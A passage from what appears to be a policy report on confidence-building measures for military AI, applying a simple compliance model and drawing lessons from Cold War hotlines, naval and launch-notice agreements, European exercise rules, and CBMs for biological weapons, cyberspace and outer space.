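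The theory is about limits on weapons, so it applies most directly to restrictive measures. Under an additive measure there may be no limit to police, and A can send flight notices without letting B's inspectors into its hangars. But A still has to worry about what the notices reveal. If they reveal an unwatched valley that B could use in an attack, A's loss from disclosure might be 4 instead of 0.25, which would raise the threshold to 80%. An even larger loss could push *g* below zero, and A would then refuse however honest it expected B's notices to be.

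Openness is riskier for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with one whose government conceals most of its affairs and whose army runs the sites. An inspection of the second country exposes many more secrets at once. An agreement to exchange test results on AI models would also expose much more in the second country. Companies in the first may already publish many of their results, while in the second, a report that a targeting model failed half its trials might be the first that anyone outside the army had heard of the model.

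AI also makes it harder to find a level of monitoring that satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitors need closer access when a military capability resembles a civilian one. Their examples are warships, which outsiders can count, and cyber weapons, which outsiders cannot. AI software is more like cyber weapons. To be sure that A was keeping a limit, B might have to examine A's code, its training data and the people using them, which would reveal a great deal about how A fights.

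The workshop participants suggest that states might give up less through disclosure if they shared some of their safety research while guarding research that makes models more capable. The two kinds of research are largely separate, and AI companies already take this approach.

That separation is harder to maintain for weapons. In UNIDIR's drone example, disclosing a fault in the navigation software makes it easier for the neighbour to believe that a crossing was an accident, but it also reveals what sort of terrain will make the drones lose their way. An army could disclose how it tests its drones and keep the failure rates secret, but then the neighbour would have less reason to believe its explanation after a crossing. It could also disclose the fault after correcting it, which would be less risky but would help only with accidents that had already happened.

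States that distrust each other sometimes accept monitoring. According to the author-interview site New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. One possible reason is that a rival that was certain to cheat under its old leader might comply under the new one.

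### Leaving in a crisis

A voluntary measure may disappear in a crisis, just when the two sides need it. A becomes less confident that B will comply, and giving away patrol routes becomes more harmful. If the loss from complying alone rose from 0.25 to 4, A would need to be 80% confident in B, but it might be only 20% confident. A could stop sending notices on the first day of the crisis and would have no legal duty to explain why.

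B would learn something from A's withdrawal. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is preparing an attack. Suppose also that A would be 60% likely to stop sending notices if it were preparing one, to hide its movements, and 5% likely to stop if it were not. When the notices stop, B should raise its estimate of an attack to about 39%. It can then put its forces on alert and telephone A's capital. If A had never sent notices, B would not have known to do either.

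The warning is much weaker if states often withdraw for other reasons. If a peaceful A suspended its notices 30% of the time, perhaps to object to a speech or a trade sanction, B should raise its estimate only to about 10%. If B treats every suspension as a sign of attack, it may mobilise against a government that was only protesting.

A and B could reduce this problem by agreeing which measures they would suspend in protest. They might cancel a yearly meeting of experts but keep open their incident channel, the agreed line between named offices on each side for warning of a dangerous event. B could then reasonably treat silence on the channel as a bad sign. Neither government could guarantee that the arrangement would hold, but each would have less reason to break off contact just to show displeasure.

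### Agreeing about the danger

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states will take part in a system of CBMs only if they interpret the risks in the same way. In the model, what a state gains from complying depends on how likely and how harmful it thinks an accident would be. If two governments disagree about that, the same measure may have a positive *g* for one and a negative *g* for the other.

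Suppose B believes that an accidental clash would do it 100 units of harm, and that sending its own flight notices reduces the yearly chance of one by 1 percentage point. The notices are then worth 1 unit to B. If the effort and lost secrecy of sending them do 0.5 units of harm, *g* is 0.5 and B has a reason to take part. If B thinks the notices reduce the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, they are worth 0.1 and *g* is −0.4. B will then refuse, and may well suspect that A has exaggerated the danger to learn B's patrol routes. American and Chinese officials have had to deal with suspicions of this kind.

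The condition may be stricter than necessary, since A and B can hold different views of AI as long as each expects to gain from the particular measure. A might fear a malfunction, while B mainly fears that A will panic and shoot. Either fear could justify flight notices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS report, traces CBMs to a narrower shared interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. He believes that even the United States and China have that interest, and cites their presidents' November 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The two sides could agree to that without sharing a view of AI in general.

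States are still likely to disagree about the risks because they have so little experience to go on. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argue that states find it hard to know how a new military technology changes the unwritten rules of war until someone has fought with it. They expect dialogue to speed up this learning, but doubt that Cold War CBMs will succeed unless states adapt them to current conditions.

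Shoker and colleagues expect shared test results to help states agree about the risks, but this is somewhat circular. Sharing results is itself one of the measures, and states must agree about the risks before they will join.

One government could publish some of its test results without waiting for the other, starting with faults that a rival could not exploit. If state A released tests showing that its commercial mapping software failed in mountains, state B's engineers could repeat them on their own software. They might find the same fault, and would not need to trust A to believe it.

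## What did confidence-building measures achieve between the Cold War rivals?

The United States and the Soviet Union are the obvious case for testing these arguments, because they adopted both additive and restrictive measures while each had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. They opened a hotline, agreed on rules for their navies, and gave each other notice of missile launches and army exercises. In 1991 they began withdrawing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without inspections. Russia's war against Ukraine has since tested the measures that remained.

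### The hotline

The American strategist Thomas Schelling and the American magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. Both governments were interested but let the talks stall until the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how badly they needed a faster way to exchange messages (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Moscow accepted an American proposal in April 1963, and the two sides signed the agreement in June. Earlier talks on nuclear arms had made no progress (Stanley Center, 2020). The hotline was the first exception, and it added a means of communication without limiting either side's arsenal.

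For the hotline, the two governments chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, over a telephone. They feared that leaders on the telephone would speak in anger or that interpreters would make mistakes. Neither side needed inspectors to check that the other was keeping the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, Washington sent the first message on 30 August 1963, a typist's test sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet, and operators then tested the line every day.

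In June 1967 Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson, who backed opposite sides, exchanged 19 messages over the hotline in six days. The most useful message came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers launched aircraft to help the ship, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin because Soviet or Egyptian commanders might have mistaken them for an attack. Kosygin, who had not heard about the ship, passed the news to Cairo and told Johnson he had. A historical note published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) also credits the hotline with preventing misunderstandings about the American fleet's movements.

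Two days earlier, Johnson had complained over the hotline that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the fighting, and pointed out that Moscow knew where his carriers were. American diplomats had already complained through ordinary channels, with little effect. This time the Soviet government checked with the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who confirmed what Johnson said, and Soviet newspapers stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson, so American officials kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

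Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline in the three weeks of crisis before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's first message, a vague appeal for peace, before the fighting began, to buy time for the Arab armies. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson made no counter-threat and told him that Israel was about to cease fire. They exchanged six messages in little more than three hours while the fighting died down. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mainly to calm judgement in Washington. The hotline helped Johnson reassure Kosygin quickly, but it had also sped up Kosygin's ultimatum.

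The speed of the line also caused problems. On 6 June a reply from Johnson reached Moscow at 18:43, 45 minutes after the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had begun negotiating. Leaders who can write to each other within minutes may act before their diplomats have learned anything useful. On 10 June a KGB officer met an American official for lunch to find out how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but by then the leaders had finished their argument.

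There is much less evidence from 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* (2013) lists that war among the crises in which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev used the line to ease tension. But researchers can readily read the messages from only one of the line's 11 known uses in the Cold War, the one in 1967. In DW's *Ukraine war*, the historian Greiner claims that leaders never used the teletype for urgent decisions and used the ordinary telephone instead. The archived messages show that he is wrong about 1967, but he may be closer to the truth about 1973. When Brezhnev threatened in a letter on 24 October to send troops to Egypt unilaterally, his ambassador read it to Henry Kissinger over the telephone, and American forces went on alert within hours.

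### Rules for navies

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing everyone on board. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of such encounters, in which ships deliberately bumped one another and aircraft rehearsed attacks. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

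Most of its clauses are restrictive. Captains may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Everyone must keep clear of a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. But neither navy gave up much that it needed in peacetime, since a captain could still follow a rival's fleet across an ocean with all his missiles on board.

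The agreement also added new practices. Each side had to warn sailors and pilots before doing anything dangerous on the high seas, and ships had to signal to each other. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the two navies created their own signalling system in the first year. Officers passed complaints through naval attachés, and delegations met every year to review the complaints. Horowitz and Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles.

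Each navy could check compliance from its own ships, because a crew subjected to a mock attack could see and photograph it. According to Pedrozo, who cites a retired admiral, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. These totals depend on what each navy chose to record as an incident. Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may not have caused the whole fall. Pedrozo's claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour for forty years is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year.

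Periods of bad relations provide better evidence. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in a war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States alleged eight violations and incidents involving Soviet ships and aircraft around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review in Moscow. A legal adviser argued that the Soviets might call this a breach of the existing agreement and demand a new one, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but refused the more lavish entertainment, and their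 hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Each side's complaints seem to have changed the other's behaviour. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when his officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, the harassment stopped. He added that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers because Moscow had complained. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the admiral commanding its Pacific fleet recalled that the Soviets backed off. All this testimony is American, but Lehman, as a member of Reagan's government, had little reason to exaggerate Soviet cooperation.

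Soviet admirals may have had their own reason to comply. Pedrozo explains that the agreement gave them a direct relationship with the US Navy, which the Soviet army did not have, and raised their standing at home.

Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, so it requires captains to stay well clear without giving a number. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about the lack of fixed distances. A year later, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the United States should reconsider fixed distances, because modern equipment can measure them easily and a captain who has to guess at a pilot's intentions may open fire. A number would also make breaches easier to prove, because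 a pilot can now claim that 200 yards was clear enough.

The two navies still met in July 2017, five months after the Porter incident, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another review in Moscow the following July. Some meetings have been several years apart. By the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Winkler expected no celebrations, though he thought the accord was meant for such times.

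### Notice of missile launches

Radar operators who see a long-range missile rising have only minutes to work out whether it is a test or an attack. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement adds a protocol, although it also restricts behaviour by ruling out test launches at a few hours' notice. Compliance is easy to judge because both countries' satellites and radar would detect an unannounced launch.

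A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, but the Russian office that mislaid Norway's notice could just as easily have mislaid an American one.

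Shoker and colleagues observed that Russia kept sending launch notices to the United States after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but promised to keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the missile's range was too short for the agreement to cover.

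New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never answered a Russian offer to keep to its limits informally. The separate 1988 agreement on launch notifications did not expire with the treaty, but continued notification has become less certain. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, published the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both governments to continue the exchange. His appeal suggests that he thought it might stop, but does not show whether it has.

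The two countries let the treaty, a restrictive measure, end. Hours later, according to The Moscow Times (2026), the Pentagon announced that they would restore a high-level military dialogue, an additive measure that had lapsed in 2021.

### From Helsinki to Vienna

The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Announcing smaller manoeuvres and inviting observers were voluntary. The Soviet Union had to report manoeuvres only in a strip of its territory 250 kilometres deep, and nobody could go there to check. In 1981 it announced an exercise called Zapad ("West") without saying how many troops would take part. Western governments estimated the number at about 100,000.

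The states met again in Stockholm in January 1984 to negotiate stricter measures. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) describes eighteen months of argument over whether to issue general declarations, as the Soviet bloc wanted, or adopt the concrete measures that the NATO countries had proposed in the first week. The talks gained momentum after Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in late 1985. They succeeded only after Moscow indicated, in the late summer of 1986, that it would accept inspections on Soviet territory.

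A state that doubted its neighbour's compliance could now name an area and ask to inspect it. The neighbour had to agree within 24 hours, and up to four inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and it could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. These limits are one answer to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since four people who spend two days on a training ground can count tanks but will learn little about a country's wider defences.

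The first Vienna Document followed in November 1990 and added a yearly exchange of data. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) requires each state to report by 15 December where its land combat units are based, down to brigades and regiments, with the number of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters in each. Each state also reports its defence budget and the weapons it plans to deploy. Other states can compare these figures with what they observe and ask a government to explain, for example, why a tank regiment is 600 kilometres from its listed base.

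The thresholds fell with each step:

| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required for | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state | Up to three a year in each state |
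| Limits on exercises | None | More than 40,000 troops only if announced a year ahead, and more than 75,000 only if announced two years ahead | One exercise in three years with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks |

The Stockholm Document set no maximum size for military exercises. A state could put 100,000 troops in the field as long as it had announced the exercise two years earlier. The Vienna Document goes further by limiting how often a state may hold very large exercises, but it doesn't cap their size either. It also limits each state to six exercises a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, only three of which may exceed 25,000.

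The OSCE explains that the rules were meant to give early warning, not to restrict where states kept their weapons. An army that is rarely allowed to gather 40,000 troops for practice will find it harder to disguise an invasion force as an exercise. Most of the signatories gave up very little, because few European armies could have assembled that many troops after the cuts of the 1990s. The restriction mattered mainly for Russia, which had enough troops to hold exercises of that size.

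### Split exercises and unanswered questions

The duty to give notice applies to exercises of at least 9,000 troops under a single command. A general staff can therefore field 32,000 troops unannounced by holding four exercises of 8,000 side by side in the same week, each under its own commander.

In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a new Zapad exercise, 300 below the threshold that would have required them to invite observers from every other state. NATO governments believed the true figure, counting related exercises nearby, was several times larger. The two sides could argue about this indefinitely because the answer depended on which exercises counted as part of Zapad.

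States can also get round the rules by holding snap drills. If a government gives its own troops no warning of an exercise, it need not tell other states until the exercise begins. On 26 February 2014, Vladimir Putin ordered a snap drill of about 150,000 troops in western Russia, close to Ukraine. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia occupied the parliament building in Crimea.

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes the 2011 update as ending an 11-year deadlock over modernising the Vienna Document's measures. But the loopholes remained, and Russia gradually participated less. In February 2021, senior Russian delegates missed the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine for the first time, according to SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document*.

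The Vienna Document also lets a state worried by a neighbour's troop movements demand an explanation within 48 hours and, if the answer does not satisfy it, a meeting within another 48 hours. Ukraine tried this in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near the border. Russia gave no real explanation and stayed away from the meeting. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022, but Russia let the deadline pass and invaded on 24 February.

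Moscow maintained that it could move troops as it liked on its own territory. That is hard to reconcile with a text that covers any militarily significant, unscheduled activity outside the troops' normal peacetime locations.

Silence can be a warning, as it would be if A stopped sending flight notices. Russia's silence added little, because satellite photographs had shown its troops for months and the US government was already publicly predicting an invasion. Diplomats wrote the procedure to clear up misunderstandings, such as when one state mistakes another's exercise for preparations to attack, but Russia was planning an actual invasion.

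### Withdrawals without inspectors

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, mainly artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992.

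These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives restricted both countries' arsenals without a treaty, data exchange or inspections. Outside estimates of the warheads withdrawn run as high as 17,000, which would be more than most arms treaties have removed. The estimates are rough because nobody outside Moscow knew how many warheads the Soviet Union started with. Figures for its tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 to about 22,000.

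The pledges were easier to accept because the weapons had lost much of their purpose, so neither president needed much trust in the other to give them up. With Germany reunited and Soviet troops going home, American nuclear shells fired from Germany would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. Bush also wanted Soviet warheads brought back under firm control before the Soviet Union broke up.

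Without inspections, the two governments could not settle later doubts. Russia says it has cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters. The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review accused Russia of violating the initiatives, which Moscow denied. The same review put Russia's remaining tactical stock at up to 2,000 weapons, far below any estimate for 1991. So Russia probably carried out most of the withdrawal, even if it kept some warheads it had promised to destroy.

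### Did better relations come first?

Desjardins suspected that governments agree on such measures when their relations are already improving, and the dates mostly fit this view. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in 1968, but the agreement wasn't signed until Nixon's Moscow summit in 1972. The Stockholm conference made little progress until Reagan and Gorbachev had met. The first Vienna Document came a year after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Bush made his nuclear offer when the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

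The hotline is the main exception. The two governments agreed on it within eight months of coming close to nuclear war, after years of fruitless arms talks. A bad enough scare may do as much as a thaw to bring about an agreement, since it convinces both sides that an accident is likely enough to justify some effort to prevent it.

Keeping a measure going seems to require less goodwill than starting one. The naval reviews continued through the early 1980s, and Russia kept sending launch notices after 2022, although the two governments probably could not have negotiated either measure in those years. In both cases, each side still wanted to avoid an accidental clash. Russia had no interest in reassuring Ukraine in February 2022, because it was about to attack.

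There is much less evidence that these measures increased general trust between the rivals. The number of naval incidents had been falling for years, but relations still collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

The Stockholm inspections are probably the best evidence that a small measure can lead to a large one. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. That December the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles and let inspectors into the bases where they had been kept. Soviet generals who had already received American officers may have found the treaty easier to accept. But Gorbachev wanted both the inspections and the treaty, and he might have persuaded his generals to accept the treaty even without the inspection near Minsk.

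## What happened in biology, cyberspace and outer space, where compliance is hard to see?

Biology, cyberspace and outer space are probably a better guide to AI than troop movements are. In all four fields, military and civilian users have much the same equipment, and outsiders see little of what either group does with it. The inspectors who visited the Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987 could count tanks, but they would have learned less from visiting a laboratory, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or anthrax.

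### The yearly forms on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its member states tried to make up for this by agreeing to send each other information every year. Experts drew up the first forms in 1987, and the members expanded them to roughly the present set in 1991. Governments are supposed to submit the forms, which cover the previous calendar year, by 15 April.

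The forms are transparency measures and limit nothing. In 2024, Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, reported interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. The experts found fault with nearly every form:

| Form | What it asks for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and high-containment laboratories | Scientists can do much of the dangerous work in ordinary laboratories |
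| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | States disagree about what counts as biodefence |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Websites report outbreaks sooner |
| C | Scientific publications | Anyone can search for most of them online |
| E | Laws and regulations | A list of laws does not show how a state applies them |
| F | Past weapons and defence programmes | States are unlikely to report anything incriminating |
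| G | Vaccine factories | Modern production makes the list less informative |

The members abolished Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, in 2011. For each remaining form, a government can tick a box on a cover sheet to say that it has nothing to declare, or nothing new.

Until 2021, fewer than half of the members sent in forms in any year. The number doing so passed 100 in 2023 and reached 113 in 2024, or about 60% of today's 189 members. The head of the convention's secretariat gave further figures in an August 2025 briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 67 governments had met that year's deadline, up from 39 in 2020. A third of the members had sent forms in each of the past six years, and 35 had never sent any, down from 62 in 2020.

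### Why forms are missing

The official who fills in the forms often has no legal power to demand information from other ministries, let alone from universities and companies. Late in 2024 the secretariat polled about 60 of these officials at a workshop. A third said the job took more than two weeks, and 42% had been doing it for only a year or two. About half said they needed help. The first set of forms takes by far the most work, because in later years officials can update the previous set.

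A government may also decide that the forms are not worth the trouble. The members called the forms "politically binding" in 1986 and still disagree about whether that makes sending them compulsory. Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which governments don't send their forms because they see little value in a system that so many others neglect.

Puscas reports that UNIDIR's experts thought unwillingness was a bigger and more persistent obstacle than lack of staff. Recent figures suggest that help matters more than this implies. Since 2022 the secretariat has run 55 training events for people from 145 member states, and the number of states that have never taken part has fallen by almost half since 2020. The secretariat has a reason to credit its own training, and it acknowledges that governments had also become more interested. But if unwillingness were the main obstacle everywhere,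 a few days of training should have made little difference.

Japan has promoted an easier way to begin, in which a government submits one form in its first year and adds others as it gathers the information. This would increase the number of participants faster than the amount of information shared.

### Why forms are wrong, and who would notice

Some errors are innocent, as when two agencies each assume that the other has reported a laboratory, or a translator chooses the wrong word for "biodefence". Puscas adds that a state may declare no major changes in a year when its biotechnology industry has advanced considerably. Readers who compare the form with public information may then suspect the government of hiding something, even though the forms are meant to reduce suspicion.

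Other errors are deliberate. Russia's delegate told the August 2025 meeting that his country had submitted forms every year since 1987. In the first few of those years the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Western governments learned how large it was from a scientist who defected in 1989, and could not have learned this from the forms. The secretariat warns that the forms were never designed to show whether a state is obeying the convention.

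Few officials check other countries' forms. In the workshop poll, 29% said they never looked at them, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% did so regularly. These officials had volunteered to attend a workshop on the convention, so officials in general may read the forms even less. Intelligence agencies may read forms that the officials ignore. Academics and campaigners could also read some of them, but about two-thirds of the governments that sent forms in 2025 restricted them to other member states. The convention has no procedure for questioning a form that looks wrong.

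The forms may be more useful to the governments that fill them in than to their rivals. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had shown them what research their own country was doing, whom to call about it, and where their laws had gaps. A government gets this benefit even if no rival reads its forms, which may help explain why participation has risen while readership is so low.

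### Why the forms are out of date

The members have made no major change to the forms since 1991. Biologists can now do on a small scale work that once needed large quantities of dangerous microbes, so a laboratory's floor space and staff numbers are a poorer guide to what it could make. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by the reporting service CBW Events, describes a dilemma in revising the forms, since simpler ones might attract more governments but provide less information, while more detailed ones might drive governments away.

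The members also need consensus to make a change. Russia wants a new form on military biological work that states carry out in other countries. Several of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought this proposal was politically motivated, and one feared Russia would use the answers for disinformation. In 2025, Iran objected to creating a new procedure for updating the forms.

Since 2022 even the members' annual meetings have dealt only with formalities. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) traces this to Russian objections about how observers may take part, which have prevented the members from adopting rules of procedure. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that delegates from 119 states came to Geneva that December for a planned three-day meeting, failed to agree on a programme of work and finished on the first day. Without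 a programme, they could not properly discuss the secretariat's report, which was on the agenda.

A separate working group has been negotiating improvements to the convention since 2023. At its session in August 2026, Russia was still pressing for its proposal on overseas laboratories, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chairman warned that some reforms might have to wait until 2032 unless next year's review conference could put them into effect at once. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the session ended with a brief procedural report, leaving the group five working days in December to finish.

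These forms have hardly changed in 35 years, although CBMs are supposed to be easier to adapt than treaties. Even a voluntary measure is hard to adapt if 189 governments must all agree to amend it. Two states that exchanged similar forms could change them much more quickly.

### Contact offices for cyber incidents

A cyber operation is even harder to observe than a laboratory, because an attacker needs only computers and can route the attack through other countries. The OSCE, whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 11 voluntary measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five in 2016. Nearly all add protocols rather than restrict behaviour. States share their national policies and lists of the terms they use, report software vulnerabilities, and name a contact office. Their experts are supposed to meet at least three times a year.

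Suppose hospital computers fail in country A, and engineers trace the attack to servers in country B. A's contact office looks up its counterpart in B, sends the technical details and asks for help. B's office may find that criminals rented the servers. It can then shut the servers down and tell A what it found. If A suspects B's government, the two can consult under the OSCE measures before A decides whether to retaliate. B has no legal duty to reply at any stage.

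The United Nations has since built a similar directory for the whole world. A group of government experts endorsed contact offices in 2021, the members agreed on the directory's details in 2023, and it opened in May 2024. More than 100 states joined within about a year. The UN invites each state to name both diplomats and technical staff, since the person who can read a server log can rarely speak for the government. In the OSCE, nearly all 57 members have named a contact.

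Both organisations test their networks by sending messages to see who answers. The UN measures also include tabletop exercises, in which officials work through an invented incident, and regular meetings to compare experience. These tests can reveal a phone number that no longer works or an official who has changed jobs, but not whether a government would answer truthfully after an attack by its own intelligence service.

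There is little public evidence of how either network has performed in a real emergency, partly because governments keep such messages confidential. In a bilateral example, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 that the offices that exchange their missile notices would also carry warnings about cyber incidents. The United States used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the message but went on denying that it had interfered. The hotline had worked better in 1967 because Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to clear up a misunderstanding.

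The OSCE measures did no better against a deliberate attack. In June 2017, fifteen months after the second set was agreed, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. A contact office could have helped engineers limit the damage, but there was no misunderstanding between Ukraine and Russia for it to resolve.

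Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop still thought that cyber CBMs had worked well at the regional level. Puscas reports that many technical specialists are less impressed, because they see the diplomats' measures as a new label for standards they had already followed for years. That existing practice may help to explain why so many states have joined. Cyber incident response teams were already in touch with one another, so a government could often name an existing office instead of creating one.

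### The check for outer space

Besides recommending voluntary measures, the UN experts who reported on outer space in 2013 provided a check for deciding whether a measure is ready to use. It consists of five questions about carrying the measure out and five about demonstrating that a state has done so:

| | Carrying it out | Demonstrating it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who should do it? | Who can confirm that it happened? |
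| What | Is the measure clearly identified and understood? | What must a state show? |
| Why | What is the benefit? | Do states understand why confirmation matters? |
| When | When should they do it? | At what point does anyone confirm it? |
| How | How should they do it? | How does anyone confirm it? |

Before a satellite manoeuvre, the operator announces the planned orbit and time to keep other satellites safe. Anyone with a suitable radar or telescope can then see whether the satellite moved as announced. By contrast, no foreigner can confirm the total in a report on military space spending, and even the finance ministry may not know which part of a communications satellite's budget is military.

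The check exposes missing answers. Applied to the biological forms, it gives clear answers in the first column and almost none in the second, because nobody is responsible for confirming the information in a form. The check cannot make governments supply the missing answers, which may be why the 2013 report had so little effect. Puscas attributes the lengthy arguments over how to carry out the measures, and the stalled process, to the difficulty of balancing openness against national security. In April 2023, the UN Disarmament Commission agreed that states should hold regular dialogues on space policy, share data on objects in orbit "to the extent practicable" and consider naming contact offices.

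Satellite companies began defining best practice among themselves to protect their investments, without waiting for diplomats. Puscas calls these efforts "unofficial CBMs". The companies had a strong motive, because a collision can destroy a satellite regardless of what diplomats have agreed.

### A pledge that others can check

States have made more progress with a restriction on testing anti-satellite missiles. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to take shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites, and invited other states to do the same. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December by 155 votes to 9, and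 by the end of 2023, 37 states had made the promise.

The pledge started with one government and needed no negotiation. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR had recommended this approach a year earlier in a panel on AI and nuclear weapons, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). She argued that a government can publicly declare a policy it already follows and then press others to match it. Horowitz, another panelist, added that the United States seldom says it won't do something.

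Any breach of the pledge would be obvious, because several governments and private companies track objects in orbit, and a destroyed satellite leaves debris that they can trace to a place and time. Nobody needs to inspect a missile base, so the pledge avoids the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which monitors learn too much.

The promise is easy to check partly because it is narrow. A state that makes it can keep its missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and develop other ways to disable satellites, such as jamming. The United States had also shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile, and most of the other 36 states had no such missile to test.

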